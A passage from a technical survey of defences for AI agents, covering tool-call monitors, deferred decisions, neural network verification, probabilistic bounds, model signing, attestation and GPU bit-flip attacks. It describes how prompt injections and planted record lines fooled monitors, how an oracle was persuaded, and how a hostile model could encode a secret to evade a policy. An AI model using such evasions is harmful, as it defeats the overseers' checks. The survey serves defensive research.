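In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call, early enough for someone to prevent it. In another 17.7%, the first alarm came at that call. The rules did poorly on R-Judge because most of its unsafe runs involve harmful content, such as bad advice, which leaves no sign in the order of tool calls.

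The monitoring software itself was probably not at fault, because three other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged the same 347 STAC attacks. But the translation of events did cause errors. It originally treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an acknowledgement, and therefore as an approval. Because "slack" contains "ack", inviting a user to Slack counted as approval for everything the agent did afterwards. Correcting this and a related error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the benign firing rate from 31.7% to 29.3%.

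The high firing rate on benign runs has a simpler cause. Each AgentDojo run contains only one user message, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. The rule "no payment without approval" then amounts to "no payment", which a list of forbidden verbs could enforce equally well. Kekatos and colleagues looked for approvals in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which the agent must get confirmation before changing a customer's records. They found an approval before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs, compared with 0.6% of STAC runs. The 29.3% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a firm whose employees approve payments, but a better one for cases where someone adds general rules to an agent that was never designed to ask for approval.

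### One real alarm in about 420

A benign firing rate of 29.3% would be a serious problem where attacks are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a successful attack and all the others are harmless. The probability that an alarm is real is then

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.701}{0.001 \times 0.701 + 0.999 \times 0.293} \approx 0.0024,$$

or about one in 420. A firm with 1,000 runs a day would get around 293 false alarms a day and a real one on most days. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the benign firing rate would have to fall to about 0.07%.

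Kekatos and colleagues conclude that their general rules are suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking actions. At this attack rate, even human review would be hard to sustain, because the reviewer would have to read hundreds of harmless runs for each attack.

### A planted line in the record

More specific rules can reduce false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flags a transfer only if the recipient has not appeared before in the account's data. On GPT-4o's banking runs, this cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across all the models in AgentDojo's records, the new rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless runs. A similar rule for emails to unknown recipients produced a smaller improvement. The payment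 rule's improvement is useful but far from sufficient, because with one attack in 1,000 runs, only about one in 340 of the new rule's alarms would be real.

Attackers can also exploit the new rule, because the monitor identifies known recipients from its own record of the run, which includes text that outsiders wrote. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each run that the rule had flagged, naming the attacker's account in the format of a genuine entry. The monitor then accepted the recipient in 94% of 403 banking runs and the attacker's email address in 99% of 203 office runs. Mentioning the account in an ordinary sentence had no effect, because the software recognised only certain formats.

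The researchers then changed the check to accept a recipient only from the response to a lookup that the agent had made. The planted line was not a response to any lookup, so the trick failed in every run. Detection and the benign firing rate did not change, so a test without an attacker could not have distinguished the secure check from the insecure one.

Data can come from a lookup and still be untrustworthy. An email that the agent asks to read is also a response to a lookup, so the rule should accept only lookups of records that outsiders cannot write to. Even a bank's transaction history may not qualify, because the rule accepts earlier senders as well as earlier recipients, and an attacker who sends the firm a penny would presumably appear there as a genuine sender. As with FIDES and CaMeL, the firm would do better to rely on a supplier list that its employees maintain.

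### Do varied attacks escape written rules?

Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, argues that a fixed set of rules cannot catch attacks that vary too much. Zhang divides attacks into patterns, each consisting of certain tool calls followed within a few steps by a forbidden one. If the patterns have probabilities $p_1 \geq p_2 \geq \ldots$, then $n$ rules can catch at most

$$p_1 + p_2 + \ldots + p_n$$

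of the attacks. Zhang derived eight rules from attacks on GPT-4o mini and tested them on eight models. The rules caught 75% of attacks on a DeepSeek model but only 6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the attacks took many different forms. Across the eight models, detection fell as the attacks became more varied, with a correlation of −0.87. Rules derived from Gemini's own attacks did no better.

The theorem assumes that each rule catches only one pattern. That may hold for a list of known attack sequences, but not for a rule about what must come before an action. "No payment without approval" covers every route to an unapproved payment, including routes that nobody has thought of. The five general rules in the replay study caught 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks across 22 models, though Kekatos and colleagues had not derived them from attacks. These rules also flagged 16.7% to 34.8% of harmless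 runs, whereas Zhang switched off any rule that flagged more than 5%. Broad rules can therefore catch varied attacks, but in these tests they also raised many more false alarms.

Zhang's measurements also have problems. They cover only the attacks that the monitor missed, although the theorem concerns all attacks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Zhang reports an entropy (a measure of variety) of 2.81 bits, which is the value for seven equally common patterns. But 81 of the 135 missed attacks fitted none of the seven patterns, and counting each of the 81 as a separate pattern would give about 5.9 bits. The seven patterns make up 40% of the missed attacks, more than the 27% that Zhang gives as the limit for eight rules. Even a limit of 27% would not explain why the new rules for Gemini failed to improve on 6%.

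Zhang's results are a good reason not to build a monitor from a list of past attacks, but they are weak evidence against rules that state what must happen before an action.

### Holding actions until more evidence arrives

Some actions look the same in an attack and in ordinary work until later in the run. *Kairos* gives the example of a programming agent that follows an online guide to set up a project. One step in the guide is to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever the agent saves a version of the code. This hook steals a secret key, but many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. A monitor that must decide when the agent installs the hook does not yet have the evidence to tell whether it is malicious.

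Kairos can therefore release an action, refuse it or defer the decision. The agent runs in a microVM. When Kairos defers a change to a file, it makes the change only in a separate copy, and the agent carries on as if the change were real. When it defers an outgoing request, it holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. In the example, the hook runs inside the microVM and tries to send the key out. Kairos refuses that request under the policy, then discards the hook before it reaches the user's real files. Kairos has to decide immediately on requests whose real answer the agent needs, such as fetching a web page.

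A written policy makes most decisions. It refuses actions that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that determine what it does, such as the recipient of a payment, come from trusted sources and its destination is allowed to receive the data. Everything else goes to an "oracle", which can be a person but was a language model in the tests. The oracle compares the action with the user's task and the trace so far. It can release only actions that the policy deferred, so it cannot override a refusal.

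On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed about as many tasks with Kairos (85.1%) as without it (82.7%). When the researchers made Kairos refuse every uncertain action instead of deferring the decision, the attack rate hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. In this test, the written policy provided the security, and deferring uncertain decisions let the agent keep completing its tasks.

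Deferral works less well on long, open-ended tasks, because later steps may depend on an action that Kairos is still holding. On a benchmark of such tasks, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without Kairos. Kairos recognises trusted and secret values by matching text, so an agent that deliberately encoded a secret key before sending it could get the key past the policy. This limitation is reasonable when the threat is a prompt injection, but serious if the model itself is hostile.

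The benchmarks simulate their tools, so the researchers replaced the microVM's file and network checks with an adapter. The attack rates therefore test the policy and the oracle, not the microVM's isolation. An attacker can also influence the oracle's decisions, because it reads some of the attacker's text. When an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds to get past the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The attacks that still worked were on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the attacker's instructions in the document as the user's own.

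## The case for verifying the model itself

The firm can overpay even when the office agent obeys every written rule, for example if the agent misreads £1,000 on a scanned invoice as £1,900 and an employee trusts its summary. Neither a monitor that checks for approvals nor a proof like Moon and Varshney's would catch the error. Advocates of verifying the model conclude that some guarantees have to be about the neural network itself.

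Another argument for verifying the model itself applies to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that an attacker who runs such a model can remove the filters around it. A proof about the weights still holds after that, whereas a proof about the surrounding software is useless.

### What a proof about a network covers

Let $f$ be the network, $X$ a region of possible inputs and $Y$ the set of acceptable outputs. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, tries to show that

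$$f(x) \in Y \text{ for every } x \in X.$$

Robustness is the property researchers study most. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits and correctly classifies one image as a 1. $X$ could contain every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, and $Y$ could contain every output that ranks 1 highest. A proof that every image in $X$ produces an output in $Y$ would cover all these images, including the ones an attacker would pick. If the property is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, which is an image in $X$ that the network misclassifies. The verifier can also run out of time without an answer.

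### A network with two neurons

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between 0 and 1, and compute

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The claim to prove, $y \leq 1.5$, is true because $y$ is the distance between the two inputs and cannot exceed 1.

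Interval analysis passes ranges, instead of single numbers, through the network. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, and $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim. The analysis treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent, but they cannot both be 1, because that would require $x_1$ to exceed $x_2$ and $x_2$ to exceed $x_1$.

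Interval analysis is a simple form of abstract interpretation, which computes with sets that are certain to contain every possible value. This makes the method sound, but the sets may be too large, which can make a true claim impossible to prove.

Splitting the problem into cases removes the excess. If $x_1 \geq x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $h_1$ is at most 1, so $y \leq 1$. If $x_1 < x_2$, the same holds with the roles reversed. The two cases cover every input, which proves the claim that $y \leq 1$. This method is called branch-and-bound, because the verifier branches into cases and bounds the output in each. It keeps splitting any case it cannot settle. If the claim were $y \leq 0.9$, splitting could not prove it, and the verifier should find a counterexample such as $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$.

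A verifier can also avoid some splitting by recording how each value depends on the inputs. When $z$ is between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the straight line $(z + 1)/2$. Therefore

$$y \leq \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1.$$

The inputs cancel out, so the claim follows without splitting into cases. In larger networks the inputs rarely cancel so completely, so the best verifiers use straight-line bounds of this kind and split into cases only where the bounds are still too loose.

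### Reluplex and the cost of splitting

Verifying a network with $n$ ReLUs can require checking up to $2^n$ cases, because each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. For 300 ReLUs, that is about $10^{90}$ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method finds the answer quickly for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

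*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes 100 networks from the field's annual competition that each encode a logical formula with up to 100 true-or-false variables. Each network can produce a certain output only if some choice of values makes its formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly determine whether any such formula can be made true. Researchers have looked for a fast general method of doing this since the 1970s without finding one.

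The worst case is not necessarily typical, however. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and starts with values that may violate some of the constraints. It then repairs the violations one at a time, splitting a ReLU into cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

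"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests its method on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier specialised tools had managed a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Among other things, the paper proves that one of the networks always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Advocates of verifying the model itself want this kind of guarantee because it covers the network's outputs across a whole range of situations.

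It still concerns only one piece of advice at a time. Whether two aircraft avoid each other also depends on how they move after each turn. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition that covers networks together with the systems they control.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 sets of problems in its main track, with 3,373 questions. The year before, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the programming agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

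The table gives the best result on some of the sets. The time limits are averages per question.

| Task | Parameters per network | Time limit | Questions settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Predicting wear in aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 6 minutes | 100% |
| Generating road images and estimating distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 17 minutes | 95% |
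| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 80% |

The original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 questions within the limit of about two minutes per question. The overall figure of 94% is harder to interpret. Nearly a third of the questions concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each, and a deliberately simple baseline tool settled 46% of all questions. But the organisers of the CIFAR-100 set had removed the images that an easy method could verify, so the 80% result on that set probably understates what the tools can do on ordinary images.

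The hardest set in the detailed results came from networks that researchers had trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of its 60 questions. In earlier tests, 36 of the 60 had taken it more than 100 seconds or remained unsolved after 1,000. Developers also currently give up a lot of accuracy to get a proof. Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 90% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One of the networks trained for verification classified 83.5% correctly, and the verifier could prove that the answer was both correct and stable under tiny changes to the pixels for 66.0%. With changes up to four times as large, the figures for a similar network were 57.2% and 35.5%.

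The regions are also often very small. In one set of problems involving a robot's camera, the proofs cover movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Other sets use a second network to generate images, such as digits slanted by different amounts, so that $X$ can include more realistic changes. These proofs cover everything the generator can produce from the chosen settings, which may not include everything a real camera would record.

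Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN did so once. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to supply a proof that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already allow for ordinary software.

A proof also covers only one set of weights, so a company that updates its model every month would have to repeat the proof each time. *Runtime-Assurance for AI* (de Niz, 2020) reserves methods such as Reluplex for networks that stay fixed after training. For networks that keep learning, it uses a run-time enforcer that replaces unsafe actions.

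### When the deployed network rounds its numbers

Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers usually run networks in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. The order of additions can then change the result. Suppose that $x = 0.4$ and a network computes

$$a = x + 16{,}777{,}216, \qquad s = x - a + 16{,}777{,}216.$$

In exact arithmetic, $s$ is 0 whatever the value of $x$. In 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven digits, $a$ rounds to 16,777,216. A computer that subtracts $a$ from $x$ first loses the 0.4 to rounding and gets $s = 0$, while one that combines the two large numbers first gets $s = 0.4$. Later layers could multiply $s$ by a million, so that it determines the network's output on one machine and has no effect on another.

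*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks built to detect and exploit differences between exact and deployed outputs. These networks misled every verifier tested. The paper argues that a verifier can be sound about exact outputs and still give no guarantee about the deployed network. Bounding the deployed network's outputs is also much harder computationally, partly because the deployment environment may vary.

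Rounding errors are usually tiny in a network trained without malicious intent, and a proof with a wide margin would probably still hold despite them. The two-neuron network has a wide margin because its output never exceeds 1 and the claimed limit is 1.5. Rounding errors are more dangerous when an attacker chose the weights, as can happen with a model from an unknown source. In that case, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic is a poor substitute for searching the model for hidden behaviour.

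*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) recommends that verifiers model the rounding in the deployed software, or that developers use quantized networks, which can avoid floating point. More recent work, such as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), aims to produce certificates that account for rounding. The competition's more modest rule is to check each counterexample by running the network in one fixed version of the software, which makes the verdicts repeatable. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that another version could give a different verdict in borderline cases.

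### From classifiers to language models

These methods are far from being able to verify a large language model. The competition includes some transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but these process images. The set designed to test verifiers on transformers contains two networks, which have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. A fairly small language model has 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 times as many as either of these and about 30 times as many as the largest network of any type in the competition.

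The competition avoids this problem for text classifiers by verifying only the last step. A language model turns a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" into a list of 30 numbers, and does the same for misspelled and reworded versions. Researchers treat each list as a point and draw the smallest box that contains all the points. The verifier then tries to prove that a small network assigns every point in the box to the same class. A proof would cover the small network but not the language model that produced the numbers. A rewording that the researchers left out could also fall outside the box.

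### What BEAVER bounds

A language model also does not have a single output for each prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, and repeats this until the response ends. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore ask how likely the response is to satisfy a property. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that the model produces the complete response $s$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER puts bounds on

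$$P = \sum_{s \text{ acceptable}} \mu(s).$$

An "oracle", which here means a fixed program, decides whether each response is acceptable.

Suppose someone asks the model for a supplier's private email address, and a response is acceptable if it doesn't contain the address. BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses, one token at a time, and always continues with the most probable unfinished branch. After some steps, it might have found refusals with a total probability of 0.60 and responses containing the address with a total of 0.25. The other 0.15 belongs to unfinished branches, which could end in either kind of response. The probability of an acceptable response, $P$, is therefore between 0.60 and 0.75. Further work can only narrow these bounds, so the user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other method of this type can resolve every response above a given probability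 with fewer runs of the model.

The tests covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each test used 300 prompts. In the table, a prompt is "risky" if BEAVER proved that the chance of an acceptable response is below 90%, and "safe" if it proved that the chance is at least 90%.

| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
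| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Wadhwa and colleagues chose requests likely to cause trouble and combined them with instructions designed to elicit harmful responses, so their results don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. The results do show that the method works on models of a useful size, taking about two minutes per prompt. On toxic text, it proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that sampled responses at random with the same budget. Random sampling is less efficient because repeated responses add no information.

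BEAVER has considerable limits. It left 40% to 54% of the code prompts undecided, even though responses in these two tests had at most 32 tokens, or around two dozen words. The number of branches grows quickly with length. BEAVER also needs the model's probabilities for each next token, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they reach only through a company's servers. It assumes the model picks tokens according to its raw probabilities, but many products adjust them.

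BEAVER's results are only as reliable as its oracle. In these tests, "toxic" meant a score of at least 0.5 from a particular classifier, and "insecure" meant a match with a list of rules. The method would bound the probability of a false statement if it had a program that recognised false statements. Such programs exist, but *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 121 works on fact-checking and formal methods, found the biggest gap in verifying the fact-checking system itself. BEAVER can therefore check the model's words, which a check on payments cannot do, but it does not solve the problem of the misleading invoice summary.

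Verifying the model itself can test whether its stated reasoning reliably predicts its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues took reasoning passages from two models, all containing draft code that passed the security rules, and bounded the probability that the final answer would also pass. The answer was provably risky for 22% of the passages from one model and 49% from the other, which a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed.

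### What statistical certificates claim

BEAVER's bounds apply to one prompt, but a deployed model receives prompts that nobody has tested. A statistical certificate uses a random sample to cover a whole distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts per task, counted how many BEAVER proved risky, and used the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method, to estimate the fraction in the whole distribution. In the privacy test, a prompt was risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of revealing an address from a leaked collection of emails. For every model, at least 42% of the prompts in that test's distribution were risky, with 95% confidence.

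Other certificates also sample the responses. Moon and Varshney cite C³LLM, which estimates the risk that a model produces harmful content during a conversation.

The confidence level allows for bad luck in the sample, but not for a choice of prompts that differs from real use. Suppose a developer tests 300 random prompts and finds no failures. The largest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

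$$(1 - p)^{300} = 0.05,$$

which gives $p \approx 1\%$. For a customer service agent with ordinary customers, this may be reassuring. An attacker does not choose prompts at random from the developer's distribution, though, and will look for the 1% that fail or for prompts outside the distribution altogether. A robustness proof does cover the attacker's choice, as long as it stays within $X$.

### What undecidability rules out

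Some critics argue that computability theory makes verification hopeless. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that if some programs have a behavioral property, such as never paying an unapproved invoice, and others lack it, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

To see why, suppose a perfect checker for the payment rule existed. Take any program $Q$ that makes no payments, and write an agent that runs $Q$ and then pays an unapproved invoice. The agent breaks the rule only if $Q$ finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, but Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

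In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply computability theory to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They assume that the AI includes every program a general-purpose computer can run, and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. Strictly containing it would then require simulating it, which they conclude is infeasible in both theory and practice.

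This is a good argument against a universal checker, but engineers do not need one. In the example above, they could put a gate between the agent and the bank that blocks any payment without an approval. The agent then obeys the rule whatever $Q$ does, and the proof does not depend on whether $Q$ finishes. Moon and Varshney's proof for PocketFlow works this way, and seL4, a much larger program, has its own proof. Rice's theorem also allows a checker to return "don't know", as sound static analyses do when they reject a safe program.

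The theorem also does not apply to a single calculation by a network of fixed size, because the calculation always finishes. For a ReLU network, a verifier could in principle work through all $2^n$ cases. The same is true of a language model with a limit on the length of its responses. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that BEAVER would eventually find $P$ exactly, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{160}$ different 32-token responses. The obstacle in both cases is the amount of computation, which better methods can reduce, as they have for ACAS Xu.

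Undecidability matters more when an agent writes and runs programs, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it is secure. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore settle for a fixed list of rules, and developers can confine the code in a sandbox. Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" would go further by requiring a proof that an AI's actions are safe according to a mathematical model of the world, but someone would first have to write that model and show that it is accurate.

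## The case for authenticating the model and the machine

A proof about a neural network covers one exact set of weights, so it does not apply if the server runs a different set. Proofs about other software have the same limit. If someone replaces the payment program, the proof does not cover the replacement. Advocates of authentication therefore want evidence that the model, the monitor and the machine are the ones the firm approved, both when the agent starts and while it runs.

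Suppose the firm rents a server for the office agent and installs an open-weight model from a public website. An attacker could alter the model on the website, on the server's disk or in its memory. The server's owner could also secretly substitute a cheaper model.

### Hashing and signing the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the firm records the hash of the weights it tested, it can later hash the copy on the server and compare the two numbers.

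The firm also needs to know that the copy it tested came from the developer, and digital signatures can help with this. The developer signs the model with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for signing models. The signer lists every file in the model's package with its hash, then signs the whole list. The list can include settings files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. These files need protection because an attacker might change a model's behaviour by editing one of them without changing the weights.

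A signature identifies who signed a model only if the key is reliably linked to its owner. OMS accepts several kinds of key, including self-signed certificates, which anyone can create in any name. It also works with Sigstore, a signing service that ties a signature to an account such as an email address. IBM signs Granite models this way, under an address at ibm.com. Users have to trust whoever controls that account and the company that vouches for it.

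Google (2025) recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads it to a public site, when a developer chooses it for an application, and when someone uses it to train another model. These checks don't protect users if someone compromised the training, because a developer can correctly sign a corrupted model. An attacker could also substitute an old version with a known weakness, because the developer's signature on that version is still valid. The firm should therefore also compare the model's hash with its own record.

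In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif points out that Sigstore signs stored model files but not the model's outputs. A valid signature on a file does not show that the server is using that file.

### Measured boot and remote attestation

The firm could install a program on the server to hash the weights and report the result. But a compromised operating system could give that program the approved file and run the model from a different one. The firm therefore also needs evidence about the operating system and the software that started it.

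Measured boot provides this evidence, beginning with code built into the hardware. Each stage hashes the next stage before running it and adds the hash to a protected register. If the register holds $m_{i-1}$ and the next component is $c_i$, the new value is

$$m_i = H\big(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i)\big),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values together. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value. An altered operating system could add false hashes after it starts, but the register already includes its own hash, and it has no practical way to get back to the approved value.

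Remote attestation lets the firm check the register from elsewhere. The firm sends the server a new random number, and the processor signs that number together with the register's value, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing a report from before the server was tampered with. To cover the model as well, the approved software has to hash the weights and either add the result to the register or refuse to load weights with the wrong hash.

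The report describes the software that the server loaded, not what has happened to it since. If an attacker exploits a bug in the approved operating system an hour after it loads, the register still holds the approved value. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that attestation does not prove that an agent is honest or that the measured software remains uncompromised.

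### Protecting memory, including the GPU's

A clean report is of little use if the server's owner can then edit the model in memory. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this by keeping the rest of the machine from reading or changing its memory. Current Intel and AMD processors can protect a whole virtual machine this way, and the result is called a confidential virtual machine. The isolation layers described earlier, such as SeKVM, protect virtual machines from one another, but the customer has to trust the layer. A confidential virtual machine is meant to stay private even if the hypervisor is hostile.

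GPUs have their own memory, which the processor's protection doesn't cover. The GPU therefore needs its own protected mode and attestation report, and an encrypted connection to the virtual machine. The firm must also check that the GPU's report and the processor's report belong together. Otherwise, an attacker could send a genuine report from one GPU while running the model on another.

| Evidence | What a successful check shows | What the firm has to trust |
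|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | This copy is identical to the one the firm tested | The program that computes the hash, and the firm's own record |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed these files | The key's owner, and whoever links the key to a name |
| Measured boot | Which software loaded, and in what order | The code and register built into the hardware |
| Remote attestation | A genuine processor reported that record recently | The manufacturer, and the secrecy of the signing keys |
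| Trusted execution environment with a GPU | The model is running in memory that other software should be unable to alter | The makers of the processor and the GPU, including their built-in software |

### When a weight changes in memory

The weights can also change after passing every check. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows so rapidly that cells in neighboring rows leak charge and their bits flip. The attacker doesn't need permission to read or write the cells that change.

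In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA A6000. They produced eight bit flips and used some of them to damage image classifiers. The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, as some cloud services allow, and the GPU's error correction had to be off.

A single bit flip can do a lot of damage because of how computers store numbers. In the 16-bit format these classifiers used, flipping one particular bit can multiply a weight by 65,536, turning 0.5 into 32,768. Flipping that bit in the ResNet50 model cut its accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. Of the four flips the researchers tried on each model, two hit this bit. The other two hit less important bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

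The firm would quickly notice a model that gets everything wrong. It would have much more trouble noticing a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that used bit flips to plant backdoors in models.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA urged customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits to detect and repair errors. On the A6000, this slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. Error correction worked against GPUHammer because the attack's bit flips were rare. The GPU can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but if three flip, it may change the data to another wrong value without reporting an error.

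A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks. With error correction off, they found 387 blocks with two flips and 2 blocks with three across four GPU models. With error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour in an A6000, and each made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. They also used such errors to give an ordinary GPU program full control of the host computer, where it could switch off any ordinary monitor.

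The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that this takeover works on all four workstation GPUs with error correction enabled, but Lin and colleagues could enable error correction only on the A6000. The researchers found no bit flips on the GPUs they tested with high-bandwidth memory, which most large models run on, though they expect future work to look for attacks on newer hardware.

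According to The Next Web, NVIDIA now advises customers to use error correction, limit which parts of the computer's memory the GPU can reach, monitor error counts, and restrict untrusted programs. The researchers say a complete fix requires new hardware.

### Checking the arithmetic

Software can also look for changed weights while the model runs. Most of a language model's work is multiplying a matrix of inputs $A$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to get $Y = AW$. Before deployment, the developer adds up each row of $W$ and stores the totals in a column $w$. During the run, the total of each row of $Y$ should equal the matching entry of $Aw$. For example,

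$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $W$ add up to 11 and 15, so the entries of $Aw$ are 41 and 93, which match the row totals of $Y$. If a fault changes the 8 in $W$ to 12, the rows of $Y$ add up to 49 and 109 instead, and the check fails.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes a checksum that adds up each column of the input matrix $A$. This can catch mistakes in the multiplication. But if the check multiplies those totals by the weights currently in memory, it will miss a weight that changed beforehand, because the same wrong weight affects both sides of the comparison.

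If $W$ has $k$ rows and $n$ columns, the check on the weights increases the amount of arithmetic by a fraction of roughly $1/n + 1/k$, or about 0.05% when both are 4,096. The actual overhead is higher because the GPU also has to move the extra data. *Not All Errors Are Equal* reduces the overhead by protecting only some of the multiplications. All such checks must tolerate rounding errors, so they can miss very small changes.

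*LM-Fix* (2025) presents another system for detecting and repairing flipped bits. The system detected up to 99% of single flips with its best settings, and it slowed the model by about 1% to 7.7%.

Bit flips can corrupt a model's stored intermediate results as well as its weights. Many services keep these results for text that several requests share, such as the firm's standing instructions to its agent. A bit flip in these results can affect every request that reuses them. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing the results after the model computes them and checking the hash before each reuse. If the hash differs, the service discards the stored results and computes them again.

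These methods suit accidental faults and fairly crude attacks. An attacker who can write anywhere in memory could change a weight and its checksum together. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping a secret key on the chip that runs the model. The design treats all memory outside the chip as untrusted and checks the weights each time they enter the chip.

SILK hides most of the check data inside the weights. When a developer rounds weights to 4 bits each, the lowest bit of many weights can change with little effect on the model. SILK chooses these bits so that each block of weights satisfies an equation that depends on a secret key. An attacker who changes a weight without knowing the key is very unlikely to satisfy the equation. The chip can start computing after some quick checks, but it holds back the results until it has fully checked the weights used to produce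 them.

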